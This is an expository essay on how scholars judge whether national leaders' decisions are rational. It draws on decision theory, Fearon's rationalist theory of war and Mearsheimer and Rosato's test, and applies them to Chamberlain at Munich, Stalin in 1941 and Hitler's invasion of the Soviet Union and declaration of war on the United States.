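# Rational or mad? How analysts judge the decisions of national leaders

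## What it means to call a leader's decision rational

Scholars of international politics call a leader's decision rational if it fits what he wanted and what he had reason to believe. Everyday speech uses the word more loosely, and commentators often call a leader mad when his choice looks disastrous. Since the 1930s they have said this of Adolf Hitler, Saddam Hussein, the Kims of North Korea, Vladimir Putin and, most recently, the leaders of both the United States and Iran. Analysts have also made the opposite mistake. They have ruled out a gamble because they thought no sensible leader would take it, and then a leader has taken it.

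A government's view of whether a foreign leader is rational affects how it responds to that leader. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening consequences that the actor would weigh and want to avoid, so it does not work on someone who does not weigh consequences. A government that concludes its opponent is mad is already inclined to rule out threats and negotiation, which leaves mostly force. The question also matters to scholars, because most prominent theories of international relations assume that states act rationally. Gluck (2023) points out in *What Makes a State Rational?* that those theories would fail if many states did not.

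### Two kinds of rationality and four questions

"Rational" can refer to two abilities. Instrumental rationality is choosing means that serve one's own goals, given what one believes. Epistemic rationality is forming and revising beliefs in line with one's evidence. A person can have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle of petrol, believing it is gin. If she mixes the drink, her act still fits what she wants and what she believes is in the bottle. Whether she was careless to believe it was gin is a separate question, which depends on evidence such as the label and the smell.

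The same entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Pressing the button fits his aims too, but philosophers disagree about whether he ought to press it. He ought to on a desire-based theory of reasons, but presumably has no such duty on a value-based theory, where reasons come from what is worth wanting. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, describes the difficulty as one about means that it would be "wicked or crazy" to take. An analyst, whose job is to forecast what the man will do, can predict that he will press the button without settling this dispute.

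Applied to a leader, the two definitions turn into four questions:

1. What did he want?
2. What did he believe, and on what information?
3. Did the choice serve the goal, given the belief?
4. Did he revise when the evidence changed?

A miscalculation is a choice that fits the leader's goals and beliefs but rests on a belief that turns out to be false. A motivated belief is a false belief that he keeps because he wants it to be true, because he ignores the people who could correct it, or because they are afraid of him. An irrational decision works against the leader's own goals as he sees the situation, or rests on beliefs that are not based on the evidence before him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives an everyday example of working against one's own goals: someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on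 the bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. The difference between motivated belief and irrational decision is one of degree. Discounting one gloomy report is a common human failing, but a leader who discounts forty and punishes the people who bring them is no longer forming beliefs from evidence.

Whether a decision was rational is a separate question from whether it succeeded, because luck can ruin a careful decision or rescue a foolish one, and the leader has to choose before he knows which it will be. It is also a separate question from whether the decision was moral. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato insist on both points in an extract from their book that UnHerd (2023) printed, where they allow that a rational policy may be "murderously unjust". A rational leader may also have unusual goals. A ruler who cares more about a shrine, a dynasty or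 his place in history than about economic growth has goals that most of his subjects would not choose, but he can pursue them competently.

This permissiveness lets an observer call any act rational, however bizarre, by inventing a goal that the act would serve. Analysts can guard against this by requiring evidence for the goal apart from the act it is meant to explain, such as earlier statements, earlier sacrifices, or a pattern of choices over years.

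### A worked example

Take a leader who can attack a neighbour or leave things alone. Score victory at 100, defeat at −100 and leaving things alone at −20, since the present state of affairs irks him. A standard model of rational choice under risk is expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and added up. If *p* is the chance of victory, attacking has an expected utility of

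100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100,

which is better than −20 whenever *p* exceeds 0.4.

Suppose the leader believes that his chance of winning is 0.7. Attacking then looks worth 40 to him, compared with −20 for not attacking, so he attacks. The true chance is 0.2, which makes attacking worth −60, so he would have done better not to attack. His arithmetic is correct, so the judgement of his decision depends on where the 0.7 came from. If his staff estimated it carefully but the neighbour had hidden its strength, he miscalculated because he had wrong information. If his staff estimated 0.2 and he dismissed their figure because he had already promised the country a victory, the 0.7 is a motivated belief. It is also a motivated belief if the staff withheld their figure because the last officer to bring bad news lost his post. An observer who sees only the attack cannot tell which of these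 happened.

Now suppose the value of leaving things alone falls to −60, perhaps because the leader expects the neighbour to join a hostile alliance, or his own generals to overthrow him if he backs down. The condition becomes 200*p* − 100 > −60, and the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.2. A leader who puts his chance of winning at 0.25 will now attack, even though he expects to lose three times out of four. By his own estimates he is right to, since attacking has an expected value of −50, which is better than −60. To outsiders, he seems to be risking his country on a war he will probably lose. But he may be judging the odds realistically and attacking only because he expects peace to be worse.

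Unusual goals can lower the threshold just as far. If the value of leaving things alone is back at −20 and a leader who cares most about his place in history values victory at 400, he attacks whenever his chance of winning exceeds 0.16.

Risk acceptance, a preference for a gamble over a sure outcome of the same expected value, can produce the same number. The scores so far already include the leader's attitude to risk. To show it separately, we can treat them as amounts of territory measured from defeat: 0 for defeat, 80 for leaving things alone and 200 for victory. A leader who values territory in proportion to its size attacks when the probability of victory, *p*, is above 80/200, which is again 0.4. A leader who values the square of his territory, so that each added province is worth more to him than the last, compares 6,400 with 40,000*p* and attacks when *p* is above 0.16. In *Rationalist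 Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) likened a risk-acceptant leader to a compulsive gambler, who will accept a series of bets that he can expect to end in the elimination of his state and regime. Fearon was unsure whether to count such a leader as rational and doubted that many had existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.

All these leaders serve their own goals as they see them. A leader would fail to do so if he believed his chance of success was 0.2, scored leaving things alone at −20, had no further goal and no love of risk, and attacked anyway. By his own reckoning, attacking scores −60, so he has chosen the worse option. Rage, exhaustion or illness might explain the choice, and analysts can call it irrational without debating what information he had.

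### Why the act alone cannot settle the matter

Outside observers see the attack but not the 0.7 or the −60, so they have to infer the leader's goals and beliefs from it. This is difficult because many pairs of goals and beliefs lead to the same act.

Economists know that people with different aims can make the same choice. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrated this with the ultimatum game, a laboratory exercise in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had interpreted as a preference for fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer, combining two aims with three beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept a given offer. Three types want only to maximise their own takings, and the other three care equally about both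 players' takings. With $100 to divide, the selfish types do best to offer $25, $50 or $50, depending on their beliefs, and the fair types $50, $50 or $67. Four of the six types therefore offer $50, and two of those four are selfish. Those two offer half because they believe a lower offer is likely enough to be refused that they would expect to end up with less money.

A second example comes from research on schooling. If a researcher assumes that young people consider their own ability when they estimate what an education will earn them, and they do not, the researcher may wrongly conclude from their choices that they do not care about earnings. Observers of foreign leaders can make the same mistake. An observer who assumes that a leader had the observer's own information, and then sees him go into a predictable defeat, will infer that he did not mind losing and may easily go on to call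 him mad.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that neither more observation nor a preference for simple explanations is enough by itself to work out what an irrational person wants. They split a person into a goal and a "planner", which turns the goal into conduct and includes all the person's skills and biases. For any conduct and any goal, some planner would produce that conduct from that goal. A leader's career might therefore come from a man who wants exactly what he does and does it perfectly, from one who wants nothing and acts by reflex, or from one who wants the reverse of everything he does and gets it wrong every time. The proof assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

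Simplicity does not single out the sensible description of a leader. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a given pair of goal and planner, and the absurd pairs are among the shortest. Anyone who has a sensible description of a person can also reverse the sign of both the goal and the planner at almost no extra length. A leader who competently seeks his country's greatness and a leader who incompetently seeks its ruin are thus about equally simple hypotheses. The argument depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann's further claim, that sensible descriptions are more complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture they support by qualitative argument. The sign reversal does not depend on that conjecture, though, and is enough to undermine simplicity as a test.

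Their solution is to add assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to err, which observation alone cannot supply. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree with one another, so they must share some of them, though not all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. An analyst who judges a leader from another political culture is therefore relying on assumptions about human nature, and ought to state them.

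With those premises in place, evidence from beyond the act itself can considerably narrow the possible explanations. Manski's remedy was to ask people for their probabilities directly. Heads of state seldom answer such questions, but private records such as minutes, cables, diaries and recordings can partly substitute, because in them the leader speaks to people he has less reason to deceive than the public. The advice he received matters as much, as do the estimates that never reached him and what happened to people who delivered unwelcome ones. Analysts can also infer expectations from preparations, since a government that sends its army out with a week's supplies expects a short war. The leader's reactions to news are also evidence, because if he believed he had a 0.7 chance of success, he should be visibly surprised when the first offensive fails and should start to hedge.

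Public statements are much weaker evidence because leaders bluff. According to the "madman theory", a leader may even bargain better if opponents think he is unstable enough to carry out an extreme threat. When archives are closed, analysts sometimes have little more than a profile at a distance. This is an assessment of a leader's personality or reasoning based on speeches, biography and witness accounts, made without examining him.

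### How rational governments end up at war

Fearon showed that the usual explanation for war between leaders who reason well, that each expected to gain by it, is incomplete. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so whatever settlement it produces, both would have done better to agree on the same settlement beforehand.

Suppose two players must divide $100, and either can force a fight that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. On average, fighting leaves each with $30 (0.5 × $100 − $20). Any division that gives each player more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than fighting. To explain a war between rational leaders, analysts have to show what kept them from agreeing to such a division. Fearon identified three possible obstacles: private information that each side has a motive to misrepresent, promises that nobody can enforce,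 and stakes that nobody can divide.

Private information matters because it can make both sides optimistic at once. If each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy them both. Fearon counted such optimism as rational only where each side knows something the other does not, because two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. A belief that one's own soldiers are braver by nature does not qualify. An honest disagreement between experts who have the same facts and find them too complicated does not quite qualify either. Fearon classed that as "bounded rationality", the reasoning of people with limited powers of calculation.

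The two sides cannot simply tell each other what they know, because each would gain by exaggerating its strength or its resolve, and so neither can believe the other. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

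A government sometimes cannot convince a rival of its strength without giving up part of its advantage. Before the war of 1904, the Russian leadership felt almost sure of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff told an imperial council that Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. These estimates cannot both be right, because the two sides' chances of winning add up to well over 100 percent. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew how much its own little-tested army had improved. Announcing this would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An outsider in 1904 who shared the general European view of Japanese strength would have thought the attack reckless, but the record of the council shows that the government knew its chances were about even.

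In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks a rising one because nobody can enforce the rising state's promises. Suppose the disputed stake is worth 1 a year, each year counts for nine-tenths of the year before, and the declining state's losses from fighting equal 1. It has an even chance of winning now, but from next year its chance will be 0.2 permanently. The stake is worth 10 over all future years, so fighting now is worth half of that minus the losses, or 4. Peace is worth only 1.9, even if the rising state hands over the whole stake this year, because from next year it will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is a tenth of the stake each year. The rising state would gladly promise to be generous later, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to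 accept later, even though it has no false beliefs about the balance of power and does not expect an invasion.

Fearon thought indivisible stakes were the weakest of the three explanations. A throne is hard to divide, as France and Prussia found when they quarrelled over the Spanish succession, but governments can usually offer side-payments or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause, because such cases are really commitment problems.

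These results assume that each state is a single decision-maker that suffers the losses from its own wars. Fearon acknowledges that he set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice. In these cases, a war can be a sensible choice for the leader but ruinous for the country, so an analyst trying to work out what the leader wanted has to consider the leader's personal interests as well as the national interest.

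### Judging the process

Because goals and beliefs are hard to observe, some scholars examine how the leader reached a decision. In an essay for PONARS Eurasia soon after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Kimberly Marten, a political scientist who studies Russia, reduced the academic definitions of rationality to three tenets. A rational actor has a set of goals and acts on them, ranks those goals more or less consistently over time, and makes a fairly complete search for information before acting. Marten found that Putin met the first two tenets but fell short on the third. Requiring consistency keeps observers from inventing a new goal to explain each act. The search for information concerns epistemic rationality, and observers can assess it without knowing how the decision turned out. Marten also suggests that the fault may lie more in the system of government than in the leader's own mind.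 A ruler whose messengers fear him can have clear, stable goals and still receive worthless intelligence.

In *How States Think* (2023), Mearsheimer and Rosato proposed a more ambitious test of process. They call a state's strategy rational if it is based on "a credible theory or some combination of credible theories" (quoted in Doğan's review of the same title) and results from deliberation. A theory is a simplified account of how some part of the world works, and it is credible if its assumptions are realistic, its causal story is logically consistent and the evidence supports it. Deliberation means robust and uninhibited debate, without silencing, coercion, lying or withholding information. Mearsheimer and Rosato applied the test to ten decisions that others had cited as irrational, including Germany's in July 1914 and Japan's to attack Pearl Harbor, and found them all rational. They concluded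 that most states are rational most of the time.

The test has merit because it ignores outcomes and treats a government as a group of people who have to reach a decision together. Gluck's main objection is that it hardly differs from the expected-utility model that Mearsheimer and Rosato reject. Holding a theory about how other states behave means, in effect, having a view of which outcomes are likely, so a leader who uses the theory to pick a policy is weighing outcomes by likelihood. Mearsheimer and Rosato reply in the book that nobody can know the probabilities in world politics. Gluck answers that rough estimates are enough. An American planner, for example, does well to give preparing for a terrorist attack priority over preparing for a British landing in Massachusetts. That seems right, since the leader in the worked example needs to know only whether his chance is above or below 0.4,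 and a theory that didn't help him judge this would be useless to him.

Gluck also argues that the claim of routine rationality is not falsifiable, because the case studies are too short to rule out rival explanations. On the American escalation in Vietnam, for instance, Mearsheimer and Rosato establish that advisers met President Johnson but give almost no detail of what was said, so they do not show that the group deliberated. In *Thinking Like a State* (Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo 2023), a published exchange, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo makes the same charge against the definition itself. She argues that it gives no way to tell real debate from a ritual staged after the ruler has decided, and that most actual cases lie somewhere between the two.

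Mearsheimer and Rosato can fairly answer that they do judge four decisions irrational by their test, including Britain's appeasement of Germany in 1938 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. But one form of deliberation they accept supports Yarhi-Milo's point. They allow that policymakers who start from the same theory and favour the same policy may reach consensus without any debate. From outside, a like-minded cabinet looks the same as a frightened one, yet the difference between them is what separates miscalculation from motivated belief.

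It is also doubtful whether even genuine debate removes error. Yarhi-Milo cites experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues in which online respondents made foreign-policy decisions alone or in groups, and the groups were just as prone to the classic biases. Mearsheimer and Rosato object that people answering a survey for a small reward behave differently from leaders with lives at stake. The objection has some force, but those who treat debate as the mark of rationality surely bear the burden of showing that it corrects mistakes.

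Requiring a credible theory is difficult because someone has to decide which theories are credible. According to *Realism meets reality* in Engelsberg Ideas, the theories Mearsheimer and Rosato consider noncredible range from the racial theories of a century ago to ideas that scholars hold today, such as the theory that leaders make threats believable by risking punishment from their own public if they back down. A leader who acted on that last theory would disagree with Mearsheimer and Rosato but would not by that alone be irrational. *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) also finds conceptual problems with tying rationality to credible theories. It adds that their book misreads psychologists, who mostly revise particular assumptions of the rational model rather than reject rationality. Deliberation is best treated as evidence on the questions about information and revision. Open argument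 makes it more likely that bad news reached the leader, but it doesn't prove that he took it in.

### Three failures of empathy

People often attribute a leader's conduct, or an expert's failure to foresee it, to a lack of empathy, which can mean two things. Cognitive empathy is working out how a situation looks to someone else, without necessarily sharing their feelings or approving of them. Affective empathy is feeling concern at another's suffering. *Understanding the Adversary* (Abbe, 2023) recommends cognitive empathy, which psychologists also call perspective taking, to military and intelligence officers because it lets them understand an adversary without giving up their own interests. Children can do it, but adults still start from their own point of view and need deliberate effort to leave it. They also need background knowledge of the other person, and analysts of foreign leaders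 usually cannot meet or question them. Psychologists lack good measures of how accurately anyone takes another's perspective, so an official's confidence that he understands an opponent is poor evidence that he does.

An observer who lacks cognitive empathy judges a leader's decision using his own numbers instead of the leader's. Suppose the leader in the worked example scores leaving things alone at −60, which gives him a threshold of 0.2, and puts his chance of victory at 0.3. He attacks. The observer, who would score leaving things alone at −20, had calculated a threshold of 0.4 and predicted no attack. Astonished, he decides that the leader is mad. This second mistake is worse than the first because it points to the wrong policy for a leader who can be deterred. A penalty of 50, certain to follow an attack whoever wins, would raise the leader's threshold to 0.45 and prevent the attack.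 So would a reassurance that raised his score for leaving things alone back to −20.

Attribution error pushes observers the same way. They explain an opponent's conduct by his character when his situation explains it as well or better. In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross named the "fundamental attribution error", a general tendency to give character too much weight and circumstance too little. The journalist Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Ode to a world-saving idea*, describes how later research complicated it. People explain a friend's good deeds and an enemy's bad ones by character, but readily cite circumstances when a friend behaves badly or an enemy behaves well. The social scientist Herbert Kelman, whom Wright quotes, saw that this makes an image of an enemy very hard to dislodge, because hostile acts confirm that the man is aggressive and conciliatory ones pass for tactics or weakness.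 Wright thinks awareness of the bias can help, though not easily or automatically. Observers can also make the opposite mistake, since some leaders really are aggressive, and someone determined to explain every act by circumstances will miss them.

A leader may also fail to see how things look to his opponent, and so misjudge his odds. Suppose he correctly believes that he has a 0.2 chance of winning if the neighbour fights. He also believes there is a 0.625 chance that the neighbour will give in without a fight, which puts his overall chance of victory at 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.2, or 0.7. If the neighbour thinks its existence is at stake and will never give in, his true chance is 0.2. His generals have made no error, and the whole gap between 0.7 and 0.2 comes from misjudging the neighbour's willingness to fight.

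A leader who misjudges an opponent's resolve has miscalculated, but the mistake may be excusable. Opponents hide or exaggerate their resolve, as we would expect from Fearon's argument. The German officials who dismissed Russian warnings as bluster in 1914 were applying a sensible rule that failed in that case. The misjudgment becomes a motivated belief when the leader had good evidence of how the other side saw things and refused to look at it.

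A leader who feels nothing for the people he kills lacks affective empathy, but this need not impair his reasoning. He gives no weight to the deaths of conscripts and foreign civilians, except so far as they threaten his position. He may be an excellent judge of what his enemies think, which makes him more dangerous. Calling him irrational mistakes a moral fault for an intellectual one and can lead to bad predictions, because it suggests that he will blunder or that no threat can influence him. He may well be indifferent to a threat to his population, but he can be expected to weigh carefully a threat to his army, his fortune or his hold on office.

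## Hitler, 1938–1941: judged reasonable, then judged insane

Neville Chamberlain and Joseph Stalin made the same kind of mistake about Adolf Hitler. Chamberlain underestimated the extent of Hitler's aims and Stalin overestimated his caution, though both had evidence to the contrary. By 1943 it was more common to call Hitler mad, and American intelligence had asked a psychoanalyst to explain his behavior.

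### What Chamberlain concluded

Chamberlain, the British prime minister, at first had a low opinion of Hitler. According to *Neville Chamberlain And Adolf Hitler settlement* (2021), he called Hitler's Germany "the bully of Europe" in 1935 and later called Hitler a "lunatic". In September 1938 Hitler was threatening to invade Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region with some three million German inhabitants. Chamberlain flew to see him at Berchtesgaden, his mountain retreat, and left with the impression that Hitler was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

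Extracts from the minutes, in The National Archives' *Chamberlain and Hitler 1938*, show the evidence Chamberlain had for judging Hitler. Hitler said he had been obsessed with racial theory since his youth and that Germans living on the frontier belonged in the Reich. Chamberlain asked whether he would be satisfied with the Sudeten Germans, because many people thought he wanted to dismember Czechoslovakia. Hitler answered that he did not want a lot of Czechs. He also claimed, falsely, that 300 Sudeten Germans had died in the unrest, and said he was ready to risk a world war rather than let the matter drag on.

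Chamberlain believed both the threat and the assurance. Lord Stanley (1938), the minister for the Dominions, reported Chamberlain's view in a secret cable to the Australian prime minister on 17 September. Chamberlain thought the risk of world war would not deter Hitler from taking the Sudetenland. But his "estimate of Hitler's character" was that if Britain first accepted the principle of self-determination, Hitler would agree to reasonable conditions for applying it, and after that would have no further territorial designs that endangered Europe.

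A week later, at their second meeting, Hitler raised his terms. According to the *Note of Meeting of U.K. and Dominions Representatives* (1938), he now wanted immediate possession of some districts where Germans were in a minority. He also refused a non-aggression pact with Czechoslovakia until it had settled the position of its Polish and Hungarian minorities. Chamberlain still told his Cabinet that he was convinced Hitler's objectives were limited and mainly racial. But according to History Today's *The Munich Conference*, Hitler had told his generals in May that he would soon use the army to "smash Czechoslovakia".

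At Munich on 29 and 30 September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany annex the Sudetenland. Chamberlain went home and spoke of "peace for our time", a phrase he immediately regretted, according to *What's the context? 30 September 1938* (2013), a post on the British government's history blog. Within a year Germany had overrun the rest of Czechoslovakia and was at war with Britain.

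Robert Wright, in *Understanding a Putin or a Hitler* (2022), calls Munich a failure of cognitive empathy. After the first meeting, at Berchtesgaden, Chamberlain's misreading of Hitler was arguably an honest miscalculation, though he had relied heavily on Hitler's own word, and Hitler had the most to gain by deceiving him. After the second meeting, it looks more like a motivated belief. Chamberlain had predicted that Hitler would become reasonable once Britain conceded the principle, and he kept his estimate even though Hitler did the opposite. Like almost everyone in Europe, he thought practically anything was better than another war like that of 1914–18.

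His ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, had similar hopes. Early that September Henderson put the chances of Hitler choosing peace at about even, and wanted the British press to portray Hitler as "an apostle of Peace". In his memoir (reissued by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019), he conceded that critics might be right to say he had not understood the Nazi mentality. He still thought the attempt worthwhile, because it meant Britain and its empire entered the war united.

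A prime minister who distrusted Hitler could also have defended giving up the Sudetenland as a way to gain time. General Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, advised the Cabinet on 20 September that if war had to come, Britain would do better to fight in six to twelve months, when its air defences would be stronger. He warned in the same note that absorbing Czechoslovakia would strengthen Germany on land.

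Chamberlain was right that race mattered greatly to Hitler, but he wrongly assumed that it would limit how much land Hitler wanted. He reasoned that a man who wanted to unite Germans would have no use for land full of Slavs. Hitler also believed that their race entitled Germans to that land.

### Stalin and the two-front war

Stalin, who had signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler in August 1939, had far more warning than Chamberlain. Steury (2006), in a review of *What Stalin Knew*, mentions a count of 87 separate, credible intelligence warnings in 1940 and 1941 of a German invasion. The attack on 22 June 1941 still surprised him. Mallinson (2021) writes that when Stalin's staff woke him with the news, he insisted that it must be sabre-rattling by German generals acting without Hitler.

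Stalin had plausible reasons to doubt that Hitler would invade, which the historian Stephen Kotkin reconstructs in *When Stalin Faced Hitler* (2017). Germany had lost the First World War because it had to fight on two fronts, so Stalin thought it would be suicidal for Hitler to attack in the east before defeating Britain. Germany was also short of supplies, and an invasion would put at risk the grain and oil it was getting from the Soviet Union. Stalin discounted what Britain and the United States told him because he knew they would be glad to see him at war with Hitler. By 21 June, 14 of the dates his agents had given for the attack had passed.

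Stalin also believed that his army would frighten Hitler. Its 25,000 tanks and 18,000 fighters outnumbered Germany's by at least three to one. Suspecting that the Germans underestimated his army, he arranged for them to visit Soviet tank and aircraft factories and let their planes photograph his bases almost unhindered. "In Hitler's shoes, Stalin would have been deterred," Kotkin writes. Stalin predicted Hitler's choice from his own estimate of the odds and view of what was worth risking.

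The two-front argument had a weakness that Stalin could have seen. Britain had no army on the continent and could not land one, so Hitler could turn most of his divisions east. Soviet military intelligence thought that about as many German divisions were facing Britain as were on the Soviet border. It estimated the number on the border at 120 to 122, but the true figure was around 200.

Stalin's theory that the German build-up was blackmail also became impossible to disprove. He expected an ultimatum demanding territory or other concessions, and the Germans fed his spies false reports that such demands were coming. Each additional division on the border was therefore as consistent with blackmail as with an invasion. He was right that his intelligence contained disinformation, but he could not tell which parts were false, and according to Kotkin he dismissed as disinformation whatever he chose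 not to believe.

The people who might have corrected Stalin were afraid. Ivan Proskurov, head of military intelligence in 1939–40, insisted on telling him the truth, and the regime shot Proskurov in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's preconceptions, and prospered. General Georgy Zhukov recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong might be taken away for "coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police. On the last evening before the German invasion, Zhukov and the defence commissar persuaded Stalin to put the border troops on alert, but most front-line units never received the order.

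Historians disagree about whether Stalin acted rationally. Gabriel Gorodetsky judged his foreign policy "rational and level-headed". Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, objects that a level-headed man would not have destroyed two-thirds of his officer corps while Hitler was trying to dominate Europe, or executed the best of his foreign intelligence service. Steury grants that some of the warnings were ambiguous and that Stalin had no particular reason to trust Churchill or Roosevelt, but holds him alone responsible for ignoring the rest. It was sensible at first to argue that Hitler would avoid a two-front war, but this became a motivated belief because Stalin had made it dangerous for anyone to challenge him.

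### The decision to invade the Soviet Union

Hitler had two main reasons for invading the Soviet Union. Steury attributes the decision to Hitler's belief that history is a life-or-death struggle between races, and to his plan for a self-sufficient German farming empire in the east. Hitler also gave his commanders a strategic reason on 31 July 1940, according to the diary of Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff. He told them that Britain was holding out in the hope of help from Russia and America. Defeating Russia, he argued, would end the hope of Russian help, and of American help too, because it would free Japan to keep the Americans busy in the Pacific.

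Hitler expected a short war with the Soviet Union. General Erich Marcks, who drew up an early plan in August 1940, allowed nine to seventeen weeks, and Hitler's directive that December called for a quick campaign that would end before the war with Britain. In keeping with this expectation, the army set aside winter equipment mainly for the smaller force it meant to leave behind as an occupation army.

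Recent events seemed to support the forecast. Germany had beaten France, which many officers considered the stronger opponent, in six weeks. Finland had held off the Red Army for months in the winter of 1939–40, exposing the damage done by Stalin's purges. But the Soviet Union had eventually won that war and was reorganising its forces in response. Unlike France, it also had a thousand miles of territory to retreat into.

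The Germans badly underestimated Soviet strength. In August 1941 Halder noted that the army had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. Steury writes that Hitler's intelligence services had served him poorly, while Stalin's had served him well. He adds that the Germans had what the Japanese would call "victory disease", overrating themselves after a run of successes.

Food and oil made the gamble look more attractive to German leaders. The British blockade had cut Germany off from overseas supplies, and it relied on Stalin's goodwill for Soviet grain and oil. Stalin thought this dependence gave Hitler a reason to keep the peace, but Hitler believed he could end it by conquest. In May 1941, officials planning the occupation recorded that Germany could continue the war only if it fed its whole army from Russia in the war's third year, and that millions of people there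 would starve as a result. Hitler also wanted the oil of the Caucasus. But a long campaign would use up fuel and food before Germany had captured the means to replace them, so the economic case for invading, like the military one, depended on a short war.

If the Red Army really could have been destroyed in ten weeks, the invasion would have served all these goals, so Hitler does fairly well on the third of the four questions. The second is harder to answer because of a remark he made in 1942 to Marshal Mannerheim, the Finnish commander. He admitted that Germany had not understood how heavily armed the Soviet Union was, and said he would have called anyone crazy who told him a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks. But he added that if he had known, the decision would have been harder, but he "would have taken the decision to invade anyhow".

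He may have been saving face in front of an ally. If he meant it, his threshold, in the terms of the worked example, was so low that even a much smaller chance of victory would have exceeded it, so the faulty estimate of Soviet strength did not decide the matter. The threshold would have been that low either because he valued an eastern empire so highly or because he expected continued peace with Stalin to end badly.

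### Strategy or ideology

Mearsheimer and Rosato call a policy rational if it comes from a credible theory and real deliberation, and they count the invasion as rational. According to Aaron MacLean's review in Engelsberg Ideas, they quote Hitler, Halder and other commanders discussing the balance of power like ordinary strategists, and they class racial and ideological motives as "secondary factors". MacLean complains that all but one of the quotations come from historians' books, and that none shows any of these men thinking in racial terms.

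The historian Geoffrey Roberts (2023), reviewing the same book in *The Political Quarterly*, is willing to accept that strategy prompted the attack. But he argues that Hitler's worldview led him to see war as the way to remove the Soviet threat, and that Hitler's ideology shaped the "exterminatory character" of the invasion. A purely strategic war did not require the mass murder of Soviet Jews or the enslavement of the Slavs.

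An invasion of the Soviet Union driven by racial theory would fail Mearsheimer and Rosato's test of rationality, because they count such theories as noncredible. Halder's diary shows that the strategic argument for invading was real. But that argument depended on the belief that Germany could defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and contempt for the Slavs was part of the reason for that belief. Kotkin attributes the German underestimate to "prejudice as well as ignorance". Ideology therefore affected both what Hitler wanted and how likely he thought he was to get it, so his strategic reasoning was not independent of it.

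A choice can be instrumentally rational in the narrow sense even when a racial fantasy lies behind it, just as the woman who mistakes petrol for gin acts sensibly given what she believes. But Hitler's fantasy combined a goal with a factual claim. The goal of giving Germans an empire at the expense of other peoples was monstrous, but evidence could not refute it. The factual claim was that Slavs could not run or defend a modern industrial state, and Hitler had evidence against it, including what his own officials saw in the Soviet factories.

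Hitler fails the test of epistemic rationality on this belief. Honest ignorance explains only part of the error, so the invasion was more than a miscalculation. He could still connect means and ends, but his goals conflicted. Many people in Ukraine and the Baltic region hated Soviet rule, and Germany was recruiting them before the invasion. Courting them would have helped Germany win the war, but its plan to take their land and food made enemies of them.

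### War with the United States

On 11 December 1941, four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Hitler declared war on the United States. His treaty with Japan did not oblige him to, since Japan was the attacker. The Soviet army had just begun to push his troops back from Moscow. Mearsheimer and Rosato consider this decision rational too, because it was based on "a credible theory for defeating Germany's great power rivals". Yet they judge the American invasion of Iraq irrational, and MacLean finds this pair of judgments so implausible that he suggests checking their method for a fault.

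Hitler had reasons for declaring war on the United States. It was already arming Britain, and in September President Roosevelt had ordered the navy to fire on German submarines in waters it was protecting, so Hitler thought open war was inevitable. Declaring war would let his submarines attack shipping off the American coast at once. It would also bind Japan, which agreed on the day of the declaration not to make a separate peace. He had promised the Japanese foreign minister in April that Germany would join in if Japan and the United States fought, and he expected the Pacific war to keep American forces busy while he defeated Russia.

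Whether these reasons were good enough depends on how likely war with the United States was anyway. Suppose keeping the United States out of the European war was worth 100 to Germany, and the early submarine campaign and the tie to Japan were worth 15 together. If *q* is the chance that the United States would have entered anyway, declaring war gives up an expected 100(1 − *q*) to gain 15, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.85. Hitler seems to have thought it was close to 1. But Roosevelt had asked Congress for war against Japan alone, and many Americans wanted to concentrate on the country that had attacked them. Hitler would have lost little by waiting a few months, and he might have learned whether he was right.

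There is little sign that Hitler examined the question. He did not ask his military staff to study how Germany could defeat the United States, and in early January he told the Japanese ambassador that he did not yet know how to do it. The industrialist Walter Rohland later recalled that Fritz Todt, the armaments minister, told Hitler in late November that Germany could no longer win the war by military means. By Rohland's account, Hitler replied that he could hardly see a political way out either. If that is accurate, Hitler had heard Todt's warning, saw no acceptable peace, and preferred to widen a war he might be losing. The decision can be made to fit his beliefs, but he had done less to check them than he had before invading the Soviet Union.

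### Langer's profile

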